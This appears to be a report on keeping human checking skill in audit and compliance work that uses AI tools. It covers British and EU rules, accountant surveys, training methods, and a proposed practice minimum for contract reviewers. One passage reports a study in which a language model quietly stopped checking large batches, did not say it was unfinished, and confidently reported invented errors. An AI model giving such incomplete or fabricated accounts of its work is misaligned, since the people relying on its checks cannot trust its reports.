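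When a machine checker stops working, some documents can wait until it is back. If an invoice is due in thirty days, the firm can leave it for a week without loss. A bank has much less time to decide whether to stop a suspicious payment, and an auditor has to sign before the company's reporting deadline. A firm could therefore let its staff's skill at checking invoices fade further than their skill at reviewing payments, even if its software is equally good at both.

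Reviewers could also flag more documents during a failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors caught by the organisation with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra skill. It also reduces the skill needed to catch 90% of errors from 8.31 units to 4.26.

For the firm with 9,700 correct invoices, this would raise the number of false alarms from 485 to 1,940. Somebody has to clear them, perhaps by phoning suppliers or passing them to a manager. The firm could manage that for a week, but doing it for a year would be expensive. The approach also works only if whoever clears the alarms can tell which ones are real, so the firm still needs a few people with checking skills.

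### Where the model may be wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers and the machine err independently. Their errors may overlap, for example because both trust a well-written but false memo. Reviewers may also defer to the machine. In either case, the team and the checker together will do worse than the sum of their squared indices predicts, and the firm will get less from its reviewers than the model suggests.

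Improving a machine checker could instead make skill more valuable, as supporters of upgrading hope, if the tool helps skilled reviewers more than unskilled ones. For example, a tool that points to a strange clause may be most useful to someone who understands the clause. Extra skill can also become more valuable as a weak checker improves if the firm tolerates only a very low false-alarm rate, below about 2.3%. This technical exception disappears once the checker catches at least half of the errors without trained staff.

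The model also assumes that people have already recognised the failure. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model looked for planted errors in academic papers and found 50% to 60% of them when it received one paper or a small batch, but only 2.8% when it received a large batch. It gave no warning that it hadn't finished, and it confidently reported errors that weren't there, including a "telepathic squirrel". A reader could easily spot an invention that absurd, but not a real error that the model had left out. Human checking skill can't protect against such a failure if nobody knows that it is needed.

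How fast skill fades is also uncertain, since the colonoscopy studies conflict. If reviewers barely get worse without practice, a firm can keep a reserve of checking skill with almost no effort.

Most of these doubts are open to measurement:

| What to measure | How | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The team's skill without the checker | Give reviewers new documents, some with seeded errors, and count hits and false alarms | Whether the firm has a reserve at all |
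| What the checker adds | Score the checker alone, then the team using it | Whether people and machine are independent, and whether reviewers defer |
| How fast skill fades | Retest the same people after long spells with little practice | How large the reserve must be |
| How long rebuilding takes | Record how long trainees need to become competent | How long the reserve must last |
| Errors that both machines miss | Test the backup on errors that got past the first checker | Whether a second machine can replace people |
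| Whether the checker still works | Retest it regularly on current documents | Whether it has failed silently |

For the first test, 100 faulty and 100 correct documents would easily be enough to distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%. A test of that size couldn't detect the loss of skill over a single period in Gan and Gan's example, because the loss is smaller than the margin of error. To learn how fast skill fades, a firm would have to test more people, use more documents or wait longer between tests.

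## What skills audit and compliance jobs now require

People who review AI output in audit and compliance need to know the subject and the tool, understand evidence and sampling, and have enough authority to reject an output. British and EU rules include most of these requirements, but only in general terms. Neither the British guidance nor the EU's AI law sets a minimum level of checking skill. The EU's strictest rules on human oversight don't apply until December 2027, and even then won't cover most document systems in audit and compliance.

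### The British guidance for auditors

The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), calls the guidance the first from any audit regulator in the world. The law firm RPC, in *The risks and rewards of AI*, describes it as non-prescriptive and meant to codify good practice that the FRC has already seen. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, notes that it creates no new auditing standards. The guidance is written for the central teams who build a firm's tools, not the auditors who review the output.

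The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three classes:

- Deficient output: the tool gives a bad answer. A language model may invent information, leave something out, distort the meaning, reason badly or contradict itself.
- Misuse of output: the answer is good, but the auditor uses it wrongly. Suppose a tool finds the leases in a set of contracts and summarises them. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.
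- Non-compliant methodology: the tool works and staff use it as instructed, but the firm's procedure still doesn't meet auditing standards.

A reviewer needs to know enough to spot faults in an AI tool's output. Audit and accounting expertise is enough for some tools, but others require a specialist. The reviewer should judge whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the client. This may involve forming an independent view, for example by listing the risks themselves and comparing their list with the tool's.

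The FRC suggests that firms teach staff when to use a tool, how to instruct it, what its known faults are, and how to avoid automation bias. Instructions matter because a tool does only what the user asks. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor hasn't asked it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable.

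According to the FRC, a firm may review less if its tool has done well in tests and its staff know how to use it. This makes sense for a tool that rarely fails, but the FRC doesn't consider that staff who review less also get less practice at checking. It does suggest stricter limits on a tool's use if reviewers may not reliably find its errors. Reviewers in experiments have missed many errors, so until a firm has tested its own staff, it should probably assume that they may not reliably find them either.

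In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the board of ICAEW's technology faculty, is disappointed that the FRC gave automation bias only a single paragraph, on page 35. The FRC also mentions the bias briefly on several other pages. It suggests teaching "strategies" for avoiding it but doesn't list any.

### What a reviewer must know to check one contract

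The FRC's imaginary firm uses AI to choose which customer contracts an auditor should test. Suppose the tool picks out a £360,000 contract for a three-year software licence with support. The customer can reclaim £90,000 if the software misses a performance target. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the FRC's example:

1. The auditor decides whether the tool suits this client, using the firm's criteria for the company, its revenue and its contracts. If the client often changes terms by email after signing, for example, a tool that reads only the signed contracts will miss the changes.
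2. The auditor looks at the whole list of chosen contracts. If the client's sales team gave generous refund rights to win business last year and hardly any of those contracts are on the list, something has probably gone wrong.
3. The tool isn't sure whether the licence and the support are separate promises, so it asks. The auditor needs to know the accounting standard to answer. Under the international standard on revenue, IFRS 15, the company can usually count the price of a separate licence like this one as soon as the customer can use the software, but must spread the price of support over three years. If the licence would sell for £240,000 alone and the support for £120,000, first-year revenue is £280,000. If they are a single promise delivered evenly over the three years, it is £120,000.
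4. The auditor reads the refund clause. The company can count the £90,000 only if it is highly probable that it won't have to reverse that revenue later. Otherwise the price for accounting purposes is £270,000 and, with separate promises, first-year revenue falls to £210,000.
5. The auditor chooses tests that fit the risk. Tracing the customer's payment to the bank statement shows that the money arrived, but not whether the customer can get it back. For that, the auditor needs evidence of how the software has performed.
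6. While testing, the auditor watches for signs of a wider problem. The FRC lists four ways the tool can fail: its instructions may leave out a kind of risky term, the model may overlook a term, it may misjudge one, or the scoring may be badly set. If this contract calls the refund a "service credit", the tool may have missed the same wording in others.
7. The auditor records on the audit file that the team used the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it chose, which risk indicators they showed, and what testing followed. The firm keeps the other documents about the tool centrally.

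Steps 3 and 4 require the knowledge auditors have always needed. An auditor who can't do these steps can't correct the tool, however well they understand language models. Steps 1 and 6 also require knowledge of the tool. The FRC warns that auditors may wrongly believe they have no responsibility for the contracts the tool didn't choose.

The FRC's example doesn't require the audit team to read a random sample of the low-scoring contracts. The FRC points out that AI can examine every item in a set, but that its findings on each item may be less conclusive than traditional testing. Suppose the client has 2,000 contracts, the tool chooses 60, and the auditor reads 60 of the other 1,940 at random. If none of those 60 contained a risky term, the auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the unread contracts did, which could still mean more than 90 contracts. To bring that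 limit down to 1%, the auditor would have to read nearly 300.

### American and international audit standards

The PCAOB had no equivalent guidance in March 2026 if the FRC's was the first of its kind. Its general standards apply to American auditors who use AI, and make the partner in charge responsible for supervising and reviewing the team's work. The PCAOB has also changed its evidence standards for auditors who analyse data with software. The changes apply to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025, and clarify how auditors should test the reliability of electronic records and follow up the items that software picks out. They concern data analysis in general, so they offer little help when a language model's output includes a clause that isn't in the source document.

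The international standards are similarly general. ISA 220 makes the engagement partner responsible for the quality of an audit, and its explanatory notes list automation bias among the things that can impair judgement. The international ethics code for accountants requires accountants who plan to use a technology's output to decide whether that is appropriate. One consideration is whether they, or an expert they can consult, understand the technology well enough to use and explain it.

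An audit partner is responsible for errors in an AI-drafted work paper, much as they are for a junior's mistakes. That gives firms a reason to employ competent reviewers, but it doesn't help them find out who is competent.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one rule on staff knowledge that applies to nearly every organisation using AI at work, and stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. In July 2026, the EU weakened the general rule and delayed the stricter ones.

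Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support its development, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The EU says the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden, especially for small companies.

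Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations don't need a standard course, an outside certificate or an AI officer to meet the AI literacy requirement. It advises them to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if it leads to harm. The requirement also covers contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf, so a bank that outsources the review of alerts must still support the AI literacy of the people who do that work.

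AI literacy is also much narrower than checking skill. The Act defines it as the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. An associate could learn that language models can produce fabricated information and still be unable to tell whether a licence and its support are separate promises.

Articles 14 and 26 come closer to describing a reviewer's job. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

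The 2026 amendments delayed both articles but left their wording unchanged. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the Annex III requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

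Most document systems in audit and compliance will remain outside these rules even then. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the amended Act as a single text, and its Annex III lists no use in auditing, bookkeeping or banks' anti-money-laundering checks:

| System | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Reads supplier invoices and drafts ledger entries | No |
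| Chooses contracts for an auditor to test | No |
| Flags suspicious payments for a bank | No |
| Compares a customer's face with their passport photo | No, if its only purpose is to confirm that they are who they claim to be |
| Scores a person's creditworthiness from payslips and bank statements | Yes, unless its purpose is to detect fraud |
| Monitors and evaluates employees' performance | Yes |

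Under the rule in the last row, an AI system that a bank used to evaluate how well its analysts review alerts would be high-risk, although the system that produces the alerts isn't. The rule is meant to protect workers from unfair decisions, but banks should consider it before they automate the testing of their reviewers. They could avoid the high-risk classification by having people do the scoring.

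Even for high-risk systems, Article 26 doesn't define "competence" or require a test of it. Its most useful part is the requirement that the people overseeing a system have authority as well as competence, which audit firms and banks could voluntarily apply to any system.

### What supervisors expect of compliance staff

An EU anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, which applies from July 2027, is more specific about AI than the AI Act is. Banks may use AI to help decide whether to take on or keep a customer, or whether to change how closely they check one. These decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate, and customers can ask for an explanation. Banks must also assess the skills, knowledge and expertise of the staff who do this work.

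An analyst who just clicks "approve" on an AI-written customer file would probably not satisfy this rule. To explain a refusal, the analyst would have to know which facts it was based on and whether they were right. If the AI system wrote that a customer's company "has links to a sanctioned person", the analyst would need to check the company register to see whether that person owns shares or merely has the same surname as a director.

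In their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models, American bank regulators asked banks to have informed people challenge their models, and said that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Analysts who clear alerts need the same three things, although the regulators were writing about the specialists who test models, long before banks used language models.

Analysts also need enough time to check the AI system's conclusions. Suppose a bank expects an analyst to clear 30 alerts in an eight-hour day, or one every 16 minutes. If reading the statements and the customer's file properly takes 25 minutes, a careful analyst can clear only 19. An analyst who is allowed to reject the system's conclusion will rarely do so if each rejection puts them further behind. A supervisor judging whether human intervention is meaningful could therefore ask for the quota as well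 as the training records.

### What accountants report

A year-long study for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland looked at how accountants use generative AI. According to ICAS (2026), researchers surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals at Beever and Struthers, a mid-sized British firm that is now part of Menzies. They also did 50 interviews, ran training activities and wrote four case studies. Herman, in *AI in accountancy How to mitigate the risks*, adds that the researchers followed four people's use of AI for six months. The case studies covered corporate finance research, comparisons for internal audit, reading board minutes to plan an audit, and extracting information from the British company register.

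| Answer | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up their tasks | 74% |
| They worry that it could produce errors or wrong decisions | 72% |
| They use it to write emails and edit text | 53% |
| They worry about client data and confidentiality | 52% |
| They use it to summarise meetings or documents | 46% |
| They use it for spreadsheets and similar software | 33% |
| AI has substantially increased their overall work rate | 22% |
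| They worry about their job security | 21% |

Most of these accountants worried about errors, but the survey doesn't show how well they find them. The gap between 74% and 22% could be partly due to time spent checking, or the faster tasks could have been a small part of the job. Since writing emails was the most common use, many respondents may have had little experience of checking AI-drafted audit work.

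For *Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement* (2025), Chai, Nicholson and colleagues drew on 22 interviews at a mid-tier British firm. They found that accountants used ChatGPT as a "sparring partner" for their ideas, but that it also encroached on their judgement. The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* reports the team's early finding that AI summaries save time but can lose important context. The team also found that accountants develop judgement by dealing with clients, working on site and being mentored.

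A reviewer who has been to the client's warehouse may notice that a summary leaves out the flood in March, but someone who has read only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Always checking summaries against the original documents, as the study recommends, would catch such omissions, though it would take some time.

The study covers a single firm that agreed to take part, so its percentages may not apply to a Big Four firm with its own tools, or to a bank. ICAS represents accountants, so it has an interest in the conclusion that human judgement is essential. But the researchers watched real work over months, which makes their account of how people use AI more convincing than a survey of expectations.

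### What employers ask for

Job advertisements should show whether employers want more judgement from juniors, as supporters of upgrading expect. PwC's analysis of advertisements supports this expectation, but it covered the whole economy, so it cannot show whether a bank, for example, is hiring analysts mainly for their knowledge of money laundering or for their speed with an AI tool.

Most predictions are that accountants' jobs will involve more judgement. In Eastern Eye's *Demand for accountants stays firm as AI changes UK hiring patterns*, Alan Vallance, ICAEW's chief executive, expects future accountants to spend more time on judgement, interpretation and ethical oversight. Scottish Financial News' *AI is reshaping accountants’ work as automation offers greater opportunities and responsibilities* reports that ACCA, another accountancy body, expects new roles in oversight and quality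 control. Both organisations train and represent accountants, so neither is likely to predict that the work will need less skill. Employers can also cut costs by moving work abroad, and Eastern Eye reports that 40% of the firms in one survey expect to do more of this.

Researchers could test these predictions by comparing 2022 and 2026 advertisements for first-year audit associates and anti-money-laundering analysts. They would count how many ask for knowledge of accounting standards, experience with a named AI tool, and skill in sampling or data analysis, and how many include responsibility for approving or rejecting work. The comparison would be imperfect, because employers copy old advertisements and list skills they don't test. Advertisements would be especially poor evidence of whether new analysts have real power to reject the software's answer, since few employers would admit that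 they don't.

### Four kinds of skill

The rules and the fieldwork together suggest the following list.

| Skill | Reviewing a client's contracts | Reviewing money-laundering alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Knows when a refund right changes revenue | Knows what ordinary payments look like for this kind of customer |
| Knowledge of the tool | Knows that it may miss a refund right under another name | Knows that it scores each transfer separately and can miss a pattern |
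| Evidence and sampling | Knows how little 60 clean contracts prove about 1,940 | Knows how many closed alerts to reopen to estimate the error rate |
| Standing to refuse an output | Can reject the tool's list shortly before the deadline | Can keep an alert open without being penalised for missing a quota |

No reviewer needs to be expert in all of these skills. A large firm can have specialists decide on the sample and test the tool, as the FRC's imaginary firm does. But the person who reads the contract still needs subject knowledge and the power to refuse, because a specialist elsewhere in the firm won't see that the refund clause contradicts the client's explanation.

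### Which skill is scarce?

People disagree about this partly because they have different firms in mind. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, points out that the FRC often assumes a firm has teams of technology and methodology specialists. Small firms don't, and rely heavily on outside suppliers. Clark adds that most AI tools in audit are new features in products that firms already use. He would have liked the FRC to suggest how firms should work with suppliers to reduce the risks. A partner in a ten-person practice may know revenue accounting very well but not know that an update last week changed how the software reads contracts.

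Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, who runs audit data analytics at RSM UK, sees a related problem in that people expect software to give the same right answer every time, but generative AI works with probabilities and can't be guaranteed to. This misunderstanding is probably the easiest gap to close. Accountants seem willing to learn, since 85% of the chartered accountants in an international survey of 2,718 people said they were willing to use AI, according to ICAS's *Accountancy demands upskilling and leadership to maximise AI transformation potential*. A firm can also explain a tool's known faults much faster than it can train an auditor, although it must repeat this whenever the tool changes.

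Subject knowledge takes years to build. Those who expect automation to erode skills think this knowledge will become the scarcest skill as managers who learned by doing the work by hand leave. Herman lists weaker training for junior staff among the pitfalls that the ICAS study identified. Others expect automation to upgrade skills and help juniors acquire subject knowledge faster, which a firm is relying on if it spends its whole training budget on AI literacy.

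Clark worries most about whether auditors will challenge an AI system that sounds confident when it is wrong. Doing so takes subject knowledge, time and a manager who accepts the delay. The invented books in Deloitte's Australian report took no expertise to spot, which suggests that time and authority can matter more than expertise. Nobody has compared the four skills directly, but the standing to challenge the system may well be the scarcest in large firms today. These firms have the experts, but they bought the software to save the hours those experts would need for checking.

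Sampling is the skill that gets the least attention, but a firm needs it to tell whether it lacks the others. Someone at the firm has to understand the figures well enough to recognize that a falling error rate may come from weaker reviewing rather than better software.

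## Which kinds of training keep or rebuild checking skill?

The most promising training has people regularly check documents without the tool and then find out what they missed. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, aviation and short experiments, and includes no studies of auditors or compliance analysts over several years. Much of what audit firms call upskilling teaches staff to use AI, which is a different skill from checking documents.

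### Operating a tool and checking it

Courses on operating a tool cover things like how to word a request and what the confidence score means. Like lessons in AI literacy, they don't teach people to check the output.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. Each did six tasks, some with a hidden defect, some with an obvious one and some with none. Better Python programmers were more effective at oversight, but people who often gave AI agents long tasks were no better at it than those who rarely did. The sample was small and participants rated their own programming skill, but the result suggests that practice with agents is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

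Courses also warn staff about automation bias, as the FRC suggests they should. According to Gan and Gan, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even in experts.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) offers a way to tell whether an exercise gives people practice at checking. It distinguishes "copyable" tasks, which people can complete by repeating the AI system's answer, from "check-requiring" tasks, which they can complete only by examining the evidence. For example, if the tool has already found a refund right in a contract, an associate who is asked whether the contract contains one can copy the answer. If the associate is instead asked which of four changes to the clause would increase first-year revenue, they have to apply the accounting rule. The right answer might be to lower the performance target to one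 the software has always met. Trattner supports the theory with simulations and has not yet tested it on people, but trainers can still use it to check whether a trainee could get full marks on an exercise by copying.

### Simulated engagements

In a simulated engagement, trainees check an invented client's files, which contain errors the trainer already knows. An associate might spend a day tracing forty invoices to orders and bank statements, then compare their work paper with the correct one. The firm loses a day of paid work per trainee and has to prepare the files, though it can reuse them.

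Carl Mayes of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, told the Thomson Reuters Institute that juniors should do this before they supervise AI, because otherwise they can't know "what good looks like". He knows of one firm whose game-like tool takes staff through one tax return after another before they see live automated output.

The best evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. Deliberate practice means working repeatedly on the difficult parts, with feedback. This result is encouraging because traditional clinical training is also a kind of apprenticeship. But many of the skills in such studies, like inserting a catheter, have clear steps and a visible result, unlike judging a client's explanation.

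Universities can also simulate the client. *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (2026) describes a mock quality audit in which either a teacher or an AI chatbot played the organisation under audit. Students had to prepare questions and judge the answers and documents they received. One student found the exercise the closest they could get to the actual job, while another thought the chatbot would never match a human who acted the part well. These opinions are about realism and don't show what the students learned.

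### Checking by hand before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's. This can also train contract reviewers if they then check each difference between the two views to find out which was right.

Having people review a contract themselves first uses up most of the time that the tool would have saved on it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people assigned to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests mostly started by grading every test themselves. A firm that did this with every document would have little reason to buy the software, so it has to choose what share of documents its staff will review this way.

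Deciding first seems to make people more independent at the time. Trattner cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced overreliance on AI. The evidence that it helps them learn is weaker. In three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than those who were only told whether they were right. People did learn from a correct explanation given after their own answer, and from AI explanations without a recommendation. A contract team should therefore probably end the exercise with a colleague's explanation of the rule, not just the AI system's list.

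The first attempt also has to be serious. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found that people's later skill at logic puzzles depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. A reviewer who marks two clauses at random to unlock the AI's list is unlikely to learn anything.

### Rotation through unaided work

Reviewers can also spend set days on real documents with the tool switched off. Suppose a reviewer handles 16 contracts a day with the tool and 4 without it. One manual day a fortnight would reduce output from 160 contracts to 148, or by 7.5%. A colleague would also have to recheck some of the manual work, because real documents have no answer key.

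Gan and Gan report that in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flight practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand. If document work is similar, an audit manager who has stopped reading leases may lose the skill of checking them, even after twenty years of practice. But the study was observational, and it measured a manual skill.

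How much unaided work people need is unknown. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated people who had to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. Compared with having no such rule, a 10% share left them with 37% more skill, a 20% share with 92% more, and a 40% share with 232% more. The paper concludes that each extra tenth brings a larger gain than the last, although in its figures the last tenth adds slightly less than the one before. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so they don't justify setting a rule of one unaided day in five.

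*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that a lost skill is in principle simple to rebuild, since hospitals can give back the practice that AI displaced. The Finnish accountants' recovery supports this. The paper also argues that the loss is easy to detect because assessment results get worse, but nobody was assessing the accountants at the Finnish firm.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work, with feedback and increasingly difficult tasks. The paper didn't test this, but the advice about feedback is sensible. A money-laundering analyst who clears alerts by hand for a week without learning which decisions were wrong may only be practising the same mistakes.

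### Seeded errors with feedback

A firm that plants errors to measure its reviewers can also use them for training by telling each reviewer soon afterwards what they missed and why. This takes reviewers only a few minutes. Most of the work falls to the experienced staff who create, track and remove the errors.

The evidence that seeded errors measure checking skill is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the seeded errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they recognised a bad rating, they often left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A firm should therefore score reviewers' final decisions as well as their objections.

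There is a good argument that meeting errors keeps people alert. According to Trattner, a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked it more than people who had only heard about them. Trattner's model shows how a warning could wear off:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + correct answers seen) ÷ (κ + all answers seen)

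Here κ is the weight reviewers give the warning, measured in observed answers. Suppose they hear that a tool is 90% reliable and give this as much weight as 20 answers (κ = 20). After 60 correct answers in a row, they would treat the tool as 97.5% reliable ((18 + 60) ÷ 80). If planted errors made six of those 60 answers wrong, they would still treat it as 90% reliable. But planted errors could also make reviewers distrust a tool that is usually right, and some auditors already reject sound advice from AI.

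Feedback on how much AI help people request may also protect their skills. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a randomised experiment with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Between exercises, some of them saw a description of how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. This feedback cut the odds of asking for a full solution by 53% and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by 51%.

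A reward of ten points for a correct answer with little or no help, and one point for a correct answer after a full solution, made no detectable difference to either. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) likewise found that performance incentives had no effect on how well people reviewed AI suggestions. Before paying a bonus for caught errors, a firm could try sending reviewers a monthly note of how often they approved an invoice without opening the original. Checking invoices is very different from adding fractions, so this may not work, but the trial would cost little.

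### Questions from a senior

Review notes were part of the old apprenticeship, and a senior can still question an associate about a work paper that an AI agent drafted. In a twenty-minute session, the associate might have to explain why the paper relies on the client's report when a bank statement was available, and what evidence would change its conclusion. With six associates, one session each a week would take two hours of the senior's time and twenty minutes of each associate's.

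The evidence is indirect. Research that Trattner reviews found that beginners learn most from worked examples when they explain the steps to themselves. An associate who has to defend a finished work paper does something similar, as long as the senior doesn't supply the answers.

Software might take over some of the questioning. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) reports the firm's view of its own AI agents. Even if KPMG is right, an associate will learn little from good questions if another AI system answers them.

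### What firms have introduced

The largest new programme is PwC's Critical Thinking & Judgment Certificate, for more than 85,000 partners and employees in the United States, Mexico and the firm's Acceleration Centers. Umesh (2026), in *PwC US to train 85,000 staff in critical thinking*, reports that it starts in December 2026 and that PwC expects everyone to finish by June 2027. PwC developed the method itself, with academics helping to validate it, and plans to offer it to universities in early 2027.

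*Can judgment be taught?* (Dunham, 2026) describes a PwC programme that opens with a test scenario to show participants their strengths and weaknesses. They then learn PwC's method, attend masterclasses and do simulations suited to their jobs. In one example, a tax specialist receives a convincing AI analysis with incomplete support and has to work out what is missing. An AI coach will help staff practise during ordinary work. PwC will judge progress by a final assessment, observation and performance feedback.

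The tax exercise is real practice at checking, but a general method may not carry over to particular documents. Trattner notes that people seldom realise without a prompt that a rule they already know applies to a new case. PwC could test whether the method carries over by planting errors in participants' ordinary work before and after the course.

Globes' *ביקרנו במחנה שבו KPMG מלמדת רואי חשבון לחשוב בצורה ביקורתית* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a camp where KPMG teaches accountants to think critically. Interns went on a treasure hunt and investigated a fraud case. Each team lost a member a few minutes into the task.

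Mayes told the Thomson Reuters Institute that one large firm had halved its technical training to make room for exercises in critical thinking. This trade is questionable, because an associate who doesn't understand accruals can't think critically about them. In the same AICPA research, which drew on conversations with more than 1,000 members, tax firms said that over half of their new staff needed remedial teaching in basics such as debits and credits.

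Other firms have relied more on controlling the tools. For *AI Use in Auditing*, a 2025 conference paper, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed seven audit partners, four auditors and managers, two technology specialists and a senior manager at a professional body. Firms said they limited deskilling by giving each tool a narrow task, making its process visible, matching tools to auditors' skills, training early-career staff in technology, and keeping AI use optional, although managers who didn't use a tool had to explain why.

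One partner thought the skills for mundane tasks could become obsolete without harm, but also saw a dilemma, because auditors need experience of manual work and would lose experience of judgement if AI took over the harder tasks. The researchers saw no loss of competence yet, but their only evidence was interviews. The firms also relied on skills their auditors had gained by doing the work manually, which training juniors in technology won't replace.

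Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 72% of auditors surveyed by Caseware, which sells audit software, felt at most moderately prepared to retrain staff for AI. The share who felt unprepared is smaller, because the 72% includes those who felt moderately prepared. In the same survey, 88% saw at least some risk to professional judgement. Thomson Reuters, another vendor, found that 48% of professionals feared AI was harming the development of independent judgement. Yet the tax professionals in its survey expected people to develop trusted judgement a year sooner.

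### Practice minimums in aviation and nuclear power

In some professions, regulations require practice instead of leaving it to the employer's discretion. The table compares two sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Pilot qualification* for airline pilots and *Licenses* for reactor operators, with a version that a contract-review team could adopt.

| | Airline pilot | Power reactor operator | Contract reviewer (proposed) |
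|---|---|---|---|
| Practice minimum | Three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Eight contracts a quarter, read in full before the AI output appears |
| Return after falling short | Three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including a simulated engine failure on take-off | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant | Eight contracts that a qualified reviewer also reads separately |
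| Rare events | Covered partly by the return rule | Loss of coolant every year, a turbine trip every two years, and many others | A tool outage and a refund right under another name every year |
| Test | Set by other rules | Operating test every year, plus a written exam | 20 planted errors every year, with no AI |
| Simulator | Allowed if approved | Allowed if it closely resembles the plant | Allowed for the test and rare events |

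Simulators are a normal part of this system. Flying's *Comparing Currency* describes their use to restore a pilot's lapsed landing practice as routine.

But neither practice minimum guarantees that people work without automation. The reactor rule counts shifts on duty, and the pilot rule doesn't require the autopilot to be off. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged more manual flying. Three years later, a government inspector found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. A rule for contract reviewers would have to count only reviews done without AI, and the firm would have to record which ones those were.

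### A practice minimum for a contract-review team

Suppose each of a team's 12 reviewers reads eight contracts a quarter. Six would be a random selection from those the tool scored as low-risk, and two would be difficult cases. Reviewers would read two or three a month, because people remember knowledge longer when they use it at intervals and because this stops them from rushing through all eight on the last day of the quarter. A colleague would then discuss with each reviewer any differences between their reading and the AI output.

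The annual test would use eight complete contracts over two days. To pass, a reviewer would have to find at least 16 of the 20 planted errors without raising too many false alarms. Someone who normally finds 90% of such errors would reach 16 about 96% of the time, and someone who finds 60% would do so about 5% of the time. Reviewers who failed would practise finding the kinds of error they had missed and take a new test before working alone again. The firm would base the pass mark, and any margin above it, on how long it might have to work without the tool.

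The obvious objection is cost. If an unaided review and discussion take two and a half hours and an assisted review takes half an hour, each reviewer spends an extra 64 hours a year. The test raises this to 80 hours, or 5% of a 1,600-hour year. For the whole team, that is 960 hours, or about £77,000 at £80 an hour. Preparing the tests and supervising reviewers who have not met the standard would add to this cost.

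The firm would also benefit, because each year the team would read 288 low-scoring contracts that nobody would otherwise have checked. If the reviewers found no risky terms, and would have noticed any that were there, the firm could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all its low-scoring contracts contained one.

Clients may not want to pay for this. Those who pay by the hour can object to two hours of reading that software could have done in minutes. If the fee is fixed, the firm bears the cost, and a competitor that skips the practice can charge less. The random sample is the easiest part to justify to a client because it tests a tool that the client's own audit relies on. A regulator could remove the competitive disadvantage by setting a minimum for every firm, though a ten-person firm might not have a second qualified reader to spare.

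The test cases would also be artificial. Reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder than usual, so the test measures their ability rather than their everyday performance. Planting errors in their ordinary work would avoid this problem. Contracts written for a test may also be too tidy. The aviation rule guards against this by requiring crews who use a simulator for their minimum to fly it as they would a normal flight, without the feature that moves the aircraft straight to another position. Similarly, a test contract should include all its schedules and amendments, not just the page that contains the error. Old contracts whose problems came to light later would be better still.

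### Can simulation replace routine work?

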